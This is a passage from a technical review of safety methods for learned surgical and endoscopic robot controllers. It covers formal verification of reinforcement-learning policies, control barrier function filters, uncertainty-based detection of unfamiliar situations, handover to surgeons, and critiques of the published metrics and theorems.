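$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{volume of the inputs in } X \text{ that lead to a forbidden output}}{\text{volume of } X}$$

The altered network's violation rate is about 29%. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, who introduced this measure, describe it as an overestimate of the probability that the property fails in use. That holds only if inputs are spread evenly over the range, and images from a real procedure are not. With the same 29% violation rate, the altered network never breaks the property if the lower half of the picture is always darker than 0.3, and always breaks it if the upper half stays between 0.8 and 0.85 and the lower half between 0.4 and 0.6.

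Even if the inputs are evenly spread, the violation rate applies to a single decision, so a small rate doesn't imply a small risk per patient. At a rate of 3%, a run of 100 independent decisions within the range would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. Consecutive images are not independent, so the real figure would differ.

### Lifting fat away from a kidney

To remove a kidney tumour, a surgeon may first have to pull aside the fat that covers it. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, trained a simulated da Vinci arm to do this. The instrument's tip approaches the tumour, grasps the fat and lifts it to a set position. The policy's inputs are the gripper's state (open or closed), the positions of the tip and its current target, and the distance between them. The policy can move the tip by 0.5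 mm in each direction.

The spine and the ribs are the main hazards. Pore and colleagues defined a safe workspace, cylindrical during the approach, in which the arm can't hit them. They ignored contact with the soft tissue near the tumour. They then wrote properties that forbid the arm from leaving the workspace, each covering one side in one phase of the task. The approach has five properties because one side has no obstacle, and the retraction has six.

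One PPO policy was trained with a penalty of 1 for leaving the workspace or touching an organ, and another was trained without the penalty. The table gives the violation rate for each limit, where x, y and z are the directions of movement.

| Limit | Trained with the penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (spine side) | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4% | 61.5% |
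| Approach, upper z | 0% | 29.8% |
| Retraction, lower x | 0% | 11.3% |
| Retraction, upper x | 0% | 20.7% |
| Retraction, lower y | 0% | 75.0% |
| Each of the other four limits | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty clearly helped, and it barely reduced task performance. From 25 starting points, the policy with the penalty exposed an average of 41% of the tumour's surface, compared with 42% for the policy without it.

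The most serious result is that the policy trained with the penalty still moves the instrument the wrong way for 24.4% of the inputs that the spine-side property covers, far above the 3.07% average across properties. Pore and colleagues acknowledge that some limits matter more than others and suggest weighting them, but a large enough improvement on other properties could still outweigh violations on the spine side. Setting a separate maximum violation rate for each property would be stricter, and this policy would fail any sensible maximum for the spine. The paper's abstract says that the analysis "guarantees safety with high confidence", which is hard to reconcile with the spine-side result.

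Pore and colleagues also trained policies with penalties for only some of the limits. One never violated the three limits it was trained on but had a 100% violation rate on a limit it was not trained on. Another had a 14.3% violation rate on one of its own limits, although they write in the text that it had none. A policy trained with the full penalty but stopped halfway averaged a 39.3% violation rate, worse than the fully trained policy that had never received a penalty. Engineers therefore have to check the exact network that will go into the robot against every limit, and repeat the check after any further training.

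To see whether the unsafe inputs come up in practice, Pore and colleagues ran the policy with the penalty for 1,000 episodes and found that the inputs it received rarely coincided with those the verification had marked as unsafe. This comparison addresses the actual risk better than the violation rate does, but they give no count, and their plots show only two of the policy's eight input variables.

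For limits on position, the map of unsafe inputs may be more useful than the percentage. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli point out that engineers can sometimes add a simple controller that corrects the network on those inputs.

### Choosing a colonoscopy controller by proof

Corsi and colleagues used verification to choose between policies. Their four properties apply the same rule to each edge of the image. When the four squares along one edge have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the other 12 squares are between 0 and 0.6, the capsule must not turn towards the bright edge. The properties allow any of the other four actions so that the policy can still find its own way out.

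The verification tool VeriNet was run on 300 policies trained with ordinary PPO and 300 trained with the limit on wall contact. The table shows how many policies had at least one counterexample.

| Property | Ordinary PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Never turn up towards a bright top edge | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Never turn down towards a bright bottom edge | 246 | 198 |
| Never turn left towards a bright left edge | 80 | 53 |
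| Never turn right towards a bright right edge | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obey all four | 0 | 3 |

For every ordinary PPO policy, some image with a bright top edge made it turn upward. The navigation tests did not reveal this, because the policies succeeded in all of them. Corsi and colleagues suggest that such images were rare in training. The uneven results across the four properties support this, because the properties differ only in direction and all the policies trained on a single colon model, whose bends may favour some directions over others.

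In one counterexample, a policy trained with ordinary PPO turned up towards the bright top edge. When Corsi and colleagues changed the sixth of the 16 brightness values by 0.18, the policy chose a safe action instead. The change is nearly a fifth of the brightness scale, although they call it insignificant, and a patch of fluid or a reflection could plausibly cause it. Its location is more worrying than its size. The sixth square is in the second row, so the top edge was equally bright in both pictures and the safe choice should have been the same.

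Training with a contact limit reduced violations of every property, though only negligibly for the right edge. Lagrangian training produced three fully compliant policies and the other method produced none, but this is weaker evidence that the limit helps. If both methods were equally likely to produce a compliant policy, all three would still come from Lagrangian training about one time in eight.

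Three of the 300 Lagrangian policies obeyed all four properties, but the results for each property would predict about ten if violations were independent. Policies that avoid one error may be more prone to another, as in the tissue-retraction study, where policies trained on some limits broke others.

Choosing the best of 300 policies by proof has an advantage over choosing by test results. The policy with the best test results may have done well partly by luck, and the role of luck is likely to grow with the number of candidates. But if VeriNet is correct, the three policies satisfy the four properties regardless of how many others failed.

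### What "entirely safe" leaves out

The proof shows only that the three policies never turn towards the bright edge in four kinds of picture, although Corsi and colleagues describe the policies as "entirely safe".

Brightness is only an indirect measure of distance. Fluid can look as bright as a close wall, and a camera that dims its light automatically could make a close wall look darker. In such a patient, the proof would still be valid for brightness but would no longer apply to the actual distance from the wall. Corsi and colleagues planned later tests with different lighting, fluid, polyps and colon movement.

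The input ranges also have gaps. No property applies when even one square has a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, when the wall is close enough to fill the top two rows (the second row then exceeds 0.6), or when the capsule faces the wall head-on and the whole picture is bright. The last case may be the most dangerous. Together, the four properties cover about 0.0014% of the volume of possible inputs. Real pictures are not spread evenly over that volume, so they may fall within the covered ranges far more often, but Corsi and colleagues don't report how often, though it would be easy to count in the simulator.

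Within the covered ranges, a policy can obey all four properties and still hit the wall. When the top edge is bright, the policy may stop turning while the capsule keeps moving forward. It may also turn left at one step and right at the next, which gets the capsule no further from the wall. The check evaluates one decision at a time and does not model where the capsule goes next, how the tissue deforms or how hard the capsule presses.

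*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this a step-wise check and contrasts it with multi-step verification, which covers whole sequences of actions. A multi-step check starts from a range of possible positions, calculates every position the robot could reach after one step, uses those positions as the next starting range, and repeats. It needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action, and every inaccuracy in the model widens the range. If the uncertainty about the tip's position grows by 0.1 mm in each direction per step, the range extends 20 mm either way after 200 steps. That fills a lumen with a radius of 20 mm, so the check can no longer rule out contact anywhere.

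A controller with memory is even harder to verify. Memory would be useful in an endoscope, because a policy that remembers where the lumen was can turn back towards it after losing sight of it. But the policy's next action then depends on everything it has seen so far, so a verifier has to work out which memories are possible. Marzari and colleagues report that most existing methods skip this step. A verifier that includes impossible memories may find counterexamples that could never occur.

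The proof also assumes that the policy always takes the highest-scoring action. PPO policies choose actions partly at random during training. If the finished controller still does, it can occasionally pick an action that the proof appears to exclude.

The check is still useful because failing it is a good reason to reject a controller, although passing it is only a weak reason to approve one. It found 597 policies that turn towards a bright wall, which makes them plainly unfit for use, even though they had passed a demanding selection.

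### Faster tools and verification during training

Tools for checking a single decision are improving, and an annual competition compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which is sensible because a false proof could put a dangerous controller into use. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, has a new way of discarding parts of the input range that need no further work, which cut the running time by more than half on one type of problem. But if every round of splitting doubles the work, halving the time allows only one more round. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

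Verification can be even faster if an incomplete answer is acceptable. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares methods that map the unsafe part of an input range. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while RF-ProVe, which uses random sampling, took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the unsafe region. On a simulated moon lander, RF-ProVe took 59 seconds and found about 76%. An engineer could use such a map to decide where a policy needs more training, but not to show that the rest of the range is safe, because the map misses some of the unsafe region.

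Sampling is also fast enough to use during training. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained a small wheeled robot to reach targets without hitting obstacles. When the robot's inputs fall within the range covered by a safety property, the software runs the current policy on random inputs from that range, calculates how often the policy would choose the forbidden action, and subtracts that fraction from the reward. If the robot hits something, the software adds a new property that forbids the same action in similar situations.

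Ordinary penalties and constraints count only collisions that have happened. The estimated violation rate also counts mistakes that the policy would make in nearby situations, so the policy needs fewer collisions to learn to avoid them. Marchesini and colleagues found that policies trained with this estimate collided less often than policies trained with ordinary penalties or constraints, and still performed well on the task.

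This approach could suit the colonoscopy controller, whose main problem seems to have been too little training on images with bright top edges. The software could generate those images directly instead of waiting for the capsule to encounter them. The 16 brightness values are simple enough for this, although Marchesini and colleagues had not tried their method on images. The method also depends on people writing good properties. Because the violation rate enters the reward as a penalty, it acts only as a soft constraint, so the finished policy would still need formal verification.

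Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with probabilistic guarantees on the estimated violation rate. In tests on standard benchmarks and real navigation robots, it reduced the number of unsafe situations and outperformed existing methods. They did not test it on surgical tasks.

Statistical verification can cover whole sequences of actions, but it does not prove that a controller is safe. An engineer runs the controller many times in a simulator, searches for episodes that break a safety rule and estimates how common they are. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), such methods handle complex systems better than formal methods do, and researchers have begun to build them into training. The Verona simulator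 already has walls that deform, so it could test the sequences that the four brightness properties do not cover. The results would apply to real patients only to the extent that the simulated colons and lighting resemble real ones.

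## Overriding unsafe commands during the procedure

The three Verona policies that passed verification could still drive into the wall when an image falls outside the four ranges that Corsi and colleagues checked. A safety filter can guard against this during the procedure by checking each command against the constraints and, if necessary, changing it before it reaches the motors. The check doesn't depend on how the command was chosen, so the same filter can work with a neural network or a surgeon. It does require the positions of the instrument and the danger, and a way to predict how the robot will respond.

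### A speed limit that tightens near the danger

Suppose a surgeon marks a spherical no-go zone with a radius r of 5 mm around a weak spot in a blood vessel. Let x be the position of the instrument's tip and c the centre of the sphere, and define

$$b(x) = \|x - c\|^2 - r^2$$

This number is positive outside the zone, zero on its surface and negative inside. As with a force limit, waiting until b reaches zero would be too late, so the filter limits how fast b may fall:

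$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\gamma\, b$$

The gain γ sets how conservative the filter is. As b shrinks, it must fall more slowly, and at the surface it may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout, b stays at or above b(0)e^(−γt), which approaches but never reaches zero. The function b is a control barrier function if, at every position outside the zone, at least one command available to the robot satisfies the condition.

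Under direct velocity control, the tip moves at exactly the commanded velocity u, so b changes at a rate of 2(x − c) · u. If the tip heads straight for the centre at speed v from a distance d, that rate is −2dv, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \gamma\, \frac{d^2 - r^2}{2d}$$

With a gain of 1 per second, the tip may approach at up to (100 − 25)/20 = 3.75 mm per second when it is 10 mm from the centre. At 6 mm, the limit is (36 − 25)/12, or about 0.92 mm per second. The limit applies only to movement towards the zone, so the tip may pull away at any speed.

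### Changing the command as little as possible

If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies it:

$$\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2(x - c)\cdot u + \gamma\, b(x) \ge 0$$

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. Suppose there is one no-go zone, the tip is 6 mm from its centre, and the policy commands 4 mm per second towards the centre and 3 mm per second sideways. The filter cuts the inward speed to 0.92 mm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The projection formula used in training would remove the inward motion completely, but only once the tip was touching the boundary. Each additional zone adds one condition to the program.

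The filter treats the limit as a hard constraint, as the epigraph method does. Its program doesn't include the reward, so progress on the task can't justify entering the zone.

Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025) applied this program to a simulated endoscopic robot that cuts early tumours out of the lining of the digestive tract (*Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*). They put a spherical zone around each tumour, because cutting into one spoils the sample for the pathologist. In three scenarios, they placed some points of the planned cut inside a zone, and the filter kept the tip outside each time. Their barrier was distance minus radius, with neither term squared. In the example above, that would allow 5 mm per second instead of 3.75 at a distance of 10 mm, so the choice of formula also affects how strictly the filter limits speed.

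The theorem that Kim and colleagues use allows the robot to follow the commanded velocity imperfectly, but it requires the velocity errors to die out at a faster rate than the gain. That is hard to guarantee in an endoscope because the tendons that bend it have slack and friction, and the joints have no room for sensors to measure how far they have moved. Kim and colleagues expect to need a model of these effects before the method works on real hardware.

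A simpler kind of filter doesn't change the policy's commands until the last moment, when it switches to a separate fallback policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, compared switching with making small corrections, using a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. The arm completed the task safely in 38% of trials with switching and 80% with small corrections.

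One safety filter learned its constraint from camera images that people had labelled as safe or failed. This approach could suit an endoscope, because labelling an image that shows the tip pressed into the wall is easier than measuring the tip's distance from the wall. But the filter relies on a neural network's estimate of future safety, which carries no formal guarantee.

### A filter around a learned surgical policy

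*SSP* (March 2026) put barrier filters around three controllers for a da Vinci arm. One was DEX, a reinforcement-learning policy that also learns from demonstrations. The others were an imitation-learning policy and a controller that follows a planned path.

The study doesn't assume direct velocity control. Its researchers trained a network on 100 demonstrations of each task to predict how the instrument moves after a command:

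$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a + \varepsilon$$

Here s is the instrument's position and orientation, a is the command, and ε is the model's error. The network learns f and g. Because the command appears only multiplied by g(s), the filter's condition is linear in the command and the optimization problem is quick to solve.

The filter enforces two barriers. The spatial barrier keeps the instrument tip out of a spherical or cylindrical region. The behavioural barrier keeps the instrument within a set distance of the nearest demonstrated state, because the learned model is unreliable far from its training data.

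The simulated tasks were reaching a needle, picking it up and carrying it, retrieving a piece of gauze, and moving a block between pegs. In each task, a no-go zone obstructed the instrument. The table shows DEX's results from 60 runs per setting.

| Task | Zone | Unfiltered: success, ignoring violations | Unfiltered: success without a violation | Filtered: success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
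| Reach needle | Cylinder | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Reach needle | Sphere | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Retrieve gauze | Cylinder | 72% | 12% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze | Sphere | 74% | 40% | 82% |
| Pick up needle | Cylinder | 94% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up needle | Sphere | 94% | 0% | 62% |
| Move block | Cylinder | 73% | 32% | 65% |
| Move block | Sphere | 73% | 27% | 55% |

The filtered DEX policy never entered a no-go zone in these 480 runs. In most settings it finished the task somewhat less often than the unfiltered policy, which is a price worth paying to avoid a vessel. (The paper also lists a success rate that ignores violations for the filtered policies. Those entries repeat the unfiltered values and are sometimes lower than the rate of success without a violation, so they can't be right.)

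The filter worked less well with the imitation policy. Without a filter, that policy picked up the needle in 99% of runs but almost always went through the zone. With the filter, it picked up the needle safely in only 12% of runs, although it entered the zone in no more than 5%. This is probably because the filter pushed the instrument off the experts' usual path, and the policy had no example of how to continue from there. If so, developers should train a policy with its filter switched on, so it learns to finish the task after a correction.

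The researchers also tested DEX on the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the surgical robot. They placed a forbidden zone between the instrument and its target, either a virtual sphere with a radius of 40 mm or a cylinder with a radius of 34 mm. Over ten trials, the policy entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it. In a test on a mock lung, the path follower steered round a spherical zone and rejoined its planned cut. That sphere had a radius of 90 mm and would take up much of a patient's lung, so a useful filter would have to work with much smaller zones.

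As the gain rose from 5 to 25, the instrument came closer to the zone, and the average safety margin fell steadily from 0.099 to 0.048. The paper gives this margin in metres, but its barrier for a sphere is a squared distance, so the trend is more informative than the values. A low gain makes the robot slow down early, which can hinder the task, while a high gain leaves less room to correct for delays and errors in the model.

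### The gap in the safety theorem

The paper's theorem states that a robot that starts in a safe state will stay safe. To allow for errors in the learned model, the filter subtracts an error bound E from the permitted approach speed. In the sphere example, the limit becomes

$$v \le \gamma\, \frac{d^2 - r^2}{2d} - E$$

With the error bound E at 0.5 mm per second, the tip may approach at up to 3.25 mm per second when it is 10 mm from the centre, and at up to 0.42 mm per second when it is 6 mm away. It has to stop about 5.5 mm from the centre, so the error bound adds about half a millimetre to the zone's radius. The study's filter makes a similar allowance for errors in the predicted position.

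This reasoning is sound if E is at least as large as any error that can occur. But in *SSP*, E is the largest error in the observed runs. According to the proof, the behavioural barrier keeps the real error below this value, but that doesn't follow, because the model can be accurate at every recorded state and wrong between two of them. A true bound also requires a limit on how quickly the error can change. If the error can change by at most k for each millimetre of movement, and every permitted state is within ρ millimetres of a measured one, the error can't exceed E + kρ. *SSP* gives no value for k.

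The permitted distance from the demonstrations also looks too large. The limit is 0.5, measured across position and orientation together. If positions are in metres, as the paper's path lengths are, the instrument could stray up to half a metre from every demonstration before the behavioural barrier stopped it. The barrier also relies on the same learned model whose errors it is supposed to contain.

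The paper's results show that the largest error measured before the filter goes into use is a poor bound on the error afterwards, because the filter sends the instrument along new paths. In 14 of the 16 settings with a learned policy, the largest error was higher with the filter than without it. It was about 4 times as high for DEX when reaching for the needle past the cylinder, and 11 times as high for the imitation policy when moving the block past the sphere.

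Some filtered controllers also entered the no-go zones. The path follower entered them in 17% of runs when reaching for the needle past the cylinder, and the imitation policy in 18% when retrieving the gauze. Both figures would have been zero if the theorem's assumptions had held. The absence of violations by DEX with the filter is good experimental evidence that this combination is safe, but the theorem adds little to that evidence.

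A behavioural barrier can be more precise if it limits the quantities the model depends on. *Actuation and Control of Passive Tendon-Driven Soft Extensions Through Rigid Manipulator Motion* (Cuiral-Zueco, López-Nicolás and Mezouar, 2026) fits a model of a soft, tendon-driven tool over a measured range of tendon lengths, and uses a barrier to keep the tendons within that range. The barrier stops the controller from using the model at tendon lengths where it hasn't been checked, though it doesn't bound the model's error.

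### Moving tissue, long instruments and late commands

The zones in these surgical tests stayed still, but a real vessel moves with each breath and heartbeat. If it moves towards the tip at speed w, the permitted approach speed falls by w. Suppose the tip is 10 mm from the centre of the zone and the vessel approaches at 5 mm per second. A filter that treats the vessel as stationary would let the tip advance at 3.75 mm per second, so the gap would close at 8.75 mm per second. A filter that accounts for the vessel's motion would subtract 5 from 3.75 and make the tip retreat at 1.25 mm per second or faster.

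The filter also needs the vessel's current position. Kim and colleagues gave their simulated robot the exact size and location of every tumour. In a patient, software would have to estimate these from the camera image, and the zone's radius would have to allow for any error. If the estimate can be wrong by 2 mm, a zone with a 5 mm radius must be widened to 7 mm.

The rest of the instrument can cause injury even if the tip stays outside a forbidden zone. The barriers in *SSP* limit only the position of the tip, so the shaft could press on a vessel without violating them. On a colonoscope, such barriers would not prevent looping.

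One remedy is to apply the condition at many points along the instrument. *Real-Time Whole-Body Safe Motion Generation for Multi-Segment Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it this way to a simulated flexible robot that moves in a plane, and includes the speed of the obstacles in the conditions. The robot succeeded without a collision in 96% of runs among stationary obstacles and 100% among moving ones, compared with about 60% and 80% without the conditions. Each control step took less than 7 milliseconds with 600 monitored points, so computing time is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The filter would also need to know the shape of the whole tube inside the patient, which most endoscopes can't measure.

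Inside a lumen, the filter would also have to limit force instead of forbidding contact. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) describes barriers that cap the contact force along a soft robot's entire body. Ng and colleagues' stomach endoscope lacked this kind of rule. The evidence for these barriers so far comes from two-dimensional simulations.

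*Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a hardware test of a simpler safety filter, which limits the force at the tip. Without the filter, an air-driven arm pushed against a flexible plate with about 121% of the permitted force. With the filter at a medium setting, the force peaked at 83% of the limit, although the simulation had predicted 58%. The paper lists the air chambers' slow response and the camera's low frame rate among the likely sources of error.

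Delay also limits the gain, because a digital filter recalculates the command at intervals and the tip keeps moving in between. On a straight approach to the sphere, the tip is certain to stay outside only if the gain multiplied by the interval is no more than 1. For an interval of 0.1 seconds, the maximum gain is 10 per second. At a gain of 25, the filter would allow almost 94 mm per second when the tip is 10 mm from the sphere's center. If the motors could reach that speed, the tip would be more than 4 mm inside the zone before the next calculation.

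### When no command satisfies both barriers

With stationary zones and direct velocity control, a command to stand still satisfies every barrier as long as the tip is in a safe position, so the filter can always find a safe command. But once the tissue moves, standing still may no longer be enough, and two barriers can require opposite motions.

In the earlier example of the 5 mm zone, if the tip is 6 mm from the centre and the vessel is approaching at 3 mm per second, the spatial barrier requires the tip to retreat at 2.08 mm per second or faster. If the behavioural barrier allows the tip to be up to 10 mm from the nearest demonstration and it is already 9 mm away, the same calculation lets it move further out at no more than (100 − 81)/18, or about 1.06 mm per second. If retreating from the vessel also means moving away from the demonstrations, no command satisfies both barriers. Moving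 sideways doesn't help, because both conditions apply to motion in the same direction.

The theorem in *SSP* assumes that a solution exists. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that one always does for a class of systems whose constraints act on independent directions of control, provided the motors can deliver any command. Real motors have limits, and *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) shows that the only commands that satisfy two barriers at once may exceed those limits. Developers should check for such conflicts before the robot is used, but according to *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022), this is difficult in general and even harder with motor limits.

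If two barriers still conflict, the filter has to relax one of them. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) accepts this for drones in the rare positions where it happens. In surgery, the choice should follow the ranking of harms. The filter would normally relax the behavioural barrier first, since a known vessel is a more definite danger than an unreliable model. But the spatial barrier relies on that model, so the robot should also slow down and alert the surgeon.

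Programmers also need to specify what the robot does when the solver finds no solution. If the software passes on the policy's original command, the robot executes it unfiltered when the patient most needs protection.

### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

A filter protects only against the dangers written into it. For example, a dropped needle violates no spatial barrier, but the policy may carry on as though the instrument were still holding it. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, tried to detect such situations by training several imitation policies on the same demonstrations and measuring how far their commands disagree. Because the policies learned from the same examples, their commands should be similar in familiar scenes but tend to diverge in new ones.

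One method records the normal amount of disagreement in familiar scenes. During a run, a statistical test compares the current disagreement with that record, and an unusual value is supposed to return control to the surgeon. The method was tested in a simulator in which a robot pushes a needle into a practice pad.

| Disturbance | Runs | What the detector did |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped at step 8 | 12 | Raised the alarm at step 30 |
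| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Raised the alarm for much of the run |
| Pad moved before the needle went in | 9 | Often raised no alarm, and the policy followed the pad |
| Pad moved after the needle went in | 27 | Raised the alarm around step 70 |

The third result is encouraging because a detector that raised an alarm at every change would be of little use in surgery, where the camera and tissue move all the time. The demonstrations included many pad positions, so a moved pad often looked like a new starting point, which the policies could handle.

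The dropped needle is more worrying, because the alarm came 22 steps late. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the robot's arm and the pad hid most of the needle, so the pictures before and after the drop looked similar. The delay in a single procedure could be longer, because they gave the detector the highest disagreement among all 12 runs at each step, and the alarm sounded as soon as any run looked unusual. The results don't show how many individual runs would have triggered it.

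The test can also raise false alarms. At its 5% significance level, it should wrongly flag a familiar situation about once in 20 checks. If the checks were independent, 20 of them would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Surgeons who repeatedly have to take over unnecessarily may start to ignore the alarm.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of danger. The policies may disagree because there are two good ways around an obstacle, and averaging them could send the instrument into the obstacle. The policies can all make the same mistake, since they learned from the same demonstrations.

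Empleo and colleagues added a barrier filter as a second layer of protection. It is meant to keep the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the wound so that the robot can't pull the needle away and tear the tissue. The filter kept the tip inside, but only in a calculation on a recorded movement. The simulator couldn't run the control loop faster than once per second, while the da Vinci Research Kit can run it at least 100 times per second. The study therefore doesn't show that the detector and the filter work together on a moving robot.

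### Stopping, retreating and handing over

The alarm in the suturing study was also not set up to trigger a takeover. The researchers let the policy continue after each detection to see what it would do, and no surgeon took part, so they did not test whether a clinician could take over in time.

A rough calculation suggests that, without other protection, a surgeon would often intervene too late. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the dropped needle goes unnoticed for 2.2 seconds, and the surgeon then needs 3 seconds to look at the picture, understand the problem and move the controls. An instrument that keeps moving at 2 mm per second will have travelled more than 10 mm by then, twice the radius of the no-go zone in the earlier example. A doctor who has supervised an uneventful procedure for half an hour may react more slowly than an expert who takes over during training, as in the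 endoscopy study by Tan and colleagues, because the expert is watching for mistakes.

The robot therefore needs a safe response of its own for the seconds before the surgeon takes control. Even a stopped instrument can injure the patient if tissue moves into it. A vessel moving towards the instrument at 5 mm per second would close a 5 mm gap in one second. The table lists other cases, with plausible first responses that developers would have to test.

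| Situation | What a simple stop leaves behind | Possible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscope tip pressed into a bend | Force on the wall, and any loop in the tube | Pull back slowly until the force falls, then stop |
| Needle halfway through tissue | A fixed needle that can tear the tissue if the patient moves | Let the gripper give way with the tissue, and wait for the surgeon |
| Gripper holding fat away from a kidney | Continued tension on the tissue | Lower the fat gently before opening the gripper |
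| Electric knife in the middle of a cut | Heat building up in one place | Switch off the current, then lift the tip |

Retreat isn't always safe either. An endoscope can usually go back the way it came, because the lumen was wide enough on the way in. But if the tip has caught on a fold, pulling can tear the wall, so a retreat also needs a force limit. Pulling a curved needle straight out would tear the tissue, so the robot has to withdraw it along its arc.

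Some robots, like the Verona capsule, can neither stop nor reverse, so developers have to build these movements in before they design the filter.

The filter is still needed after the surgeon takes control, because a surprised person may move abruptly. Empleo and colleagues note that their barrier can stay active under manual control. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts the filter after the step that blends the user's commands with the robot's, so it checks the final command before the motors carry it out. The robot can then pass control to the surgeon gradually while the no-go zones continue to apply.

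The surgeon must still be able to switch the filter off. If the vessel inside a no-go zone starts to bleed, the surgeon may have to enter the zone to clamp it, and a filter that blocked the instrument would endanger the patient. A separate pedal could suspend a single zone for as long as the surgeon holds it down, while the other zones stay active. The policy should not be able to suspend any zone.

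## Testing learned endoscope controllers

Researchers have tested learned endoscope controllers mostly in simulated organs, plastic training models and organs taken from pigs. Few of these controllers have any limit on how hard they press on the organ wall. The tests therefore show how well a controller navigates, but give only indirect evidence of how gently it would treat a patient.

### Simulated colons

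The most detailed safety figures come from Tan and colleagues, whose method, HI-PPO (human-intervention PPO), lets a human expert take over during training. Their simulated robot is the bending tip of a commercial colonoscope. Software estimates depth from the camera image and marks the centre of the most distant region as the next target. The policy can move the tip by up to 1 mm in each direction every tenth of a second and bend it in steps of 5 degrees.

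Early in training, the expert watched the same picture as the policy and took over with a keyboard when the policy got stuck or made a risky move. An extra term in the training objective rewarded the policy for acting as the expert did. The paper is inconsistent about the 2.5-point penalty for a takeover. The equation subtracts the points once per takeover, but the printed algorithm subtracts them at every step, so the policy would lose 250 points in a ten-second takeover. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version Tan and colleagues ran.

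A fixed rule handles loss of view. When the visible lumen fills less than 5% of the picture, the scope stops advancing but can still bend to look around. After five seconds without a view, it backs out along its last 50 recorded positions, at no more than 0.5 mm per second, until the lumen is visible again. But the software records ten positions a second, so the last 50 come from the five seconds when the scope wasn't advancing, and the rule as printed would barely withdraw it. The actual software may skip those positions, but a test should confirm that the scope withdraws.

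Tan and colleagues trained five policies in a simple colon and kept the 200 versions with the highest success rates. They trained those further in a harder colon, then tested the best ten in a third. They report the trajectory error, which is the average distance between the path of the endoscope's tip and the centreline of the colon, and a security score on which 1 is best. They don't report a success rate or the number of test runs.

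| Controller | Trajectory error, whole colon | Trajectory error, sigmoid colon | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14.14 mm | 33.38 mm | 0.732 |
| PPO with a contact limit, as in Verona | 10.70 mm | 22.15 mm | 0.783 |
| HI-PPO | 8.02 mm | 16.15 mm | 0.862 |
| Human expert | 8.03 mm | 17.12 mm | 0.885 |

HI-PPO matched the expert on trajectory error and came close on the security score. Its error was largest in the sigmoid colon, where more than half of all perforations occur. In a stretch 30 mm wide, the wall would be only 15 mm from the centreline.

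Trajectory error is also a poor indicator of contact. HI-PPO followed the centreline most closely in the rectum, with an error of 2.4 mm, but its security score was lowest there, at 0.775.

### What the security score can hide

The score subtracts three penalties from 1:

$$S = 1 - \left(0.4\,\frac{n_{\text{close}}}{N} + 0.5\,\frac{C}{N} + 0.1\,\frac{\bar F}{F_{\text{thr}}}\right)$$

Here N is the number of steps, n_close is the number of steps with the tip less than 5 mm from the wall, and C is the number of collisions. F̄ is the average force per collision, and F_thr is a force threshold, for which the paper gives no value.

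The table applies the formula to four invented runs of 1,000 steps. Each run has 100 steps close to the wall, and the threshold is 5 N.

| Collisions in the run | Security score |
|---|---|
| Ten of 2 N | 0.915 |
| Nine of 2 N and one of 20 N | 0.879 |
| One of 5 N | 0.860 |
| One of 5 N and nine of 0.5 N | 0.936 |

The run with a 20 N blow scores higher than the run with a single 5 N touch. Adding nine light touches to the 5 N run raises its score from 0.860 to 0.936 because they lower the average force. A run without collisions has no score, because calculating its average force would require dividing by zero.

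The separate collision figures are more useful, but mixed. In the sigmoid colon, HI-PPO hit the wall 8 times and ordinary PPO 29 times. In the rectum, HI-PPO hit it 10 times and PPO only 6, although the text describes HI-PPO's count as lower. HI-PPO's collisions there were gentler, mostly between 2.0 and 2.8 N, compared with 3.5 to 5.0 N for PPO. These forces come from a simulator with a rigid wall and include only contact at the tip.

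### A robot whose body follows its tip

In *Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data*, Gao, Qian and colleagues (2026) address the body of the endoscope, which HI-PPO leaves out, by having it follow the path the tip has already taken. If this works in real bowel, it should keep the body off the wall and prevent looping, so a controller that steers the tip safely would also protect the rest of the colon.

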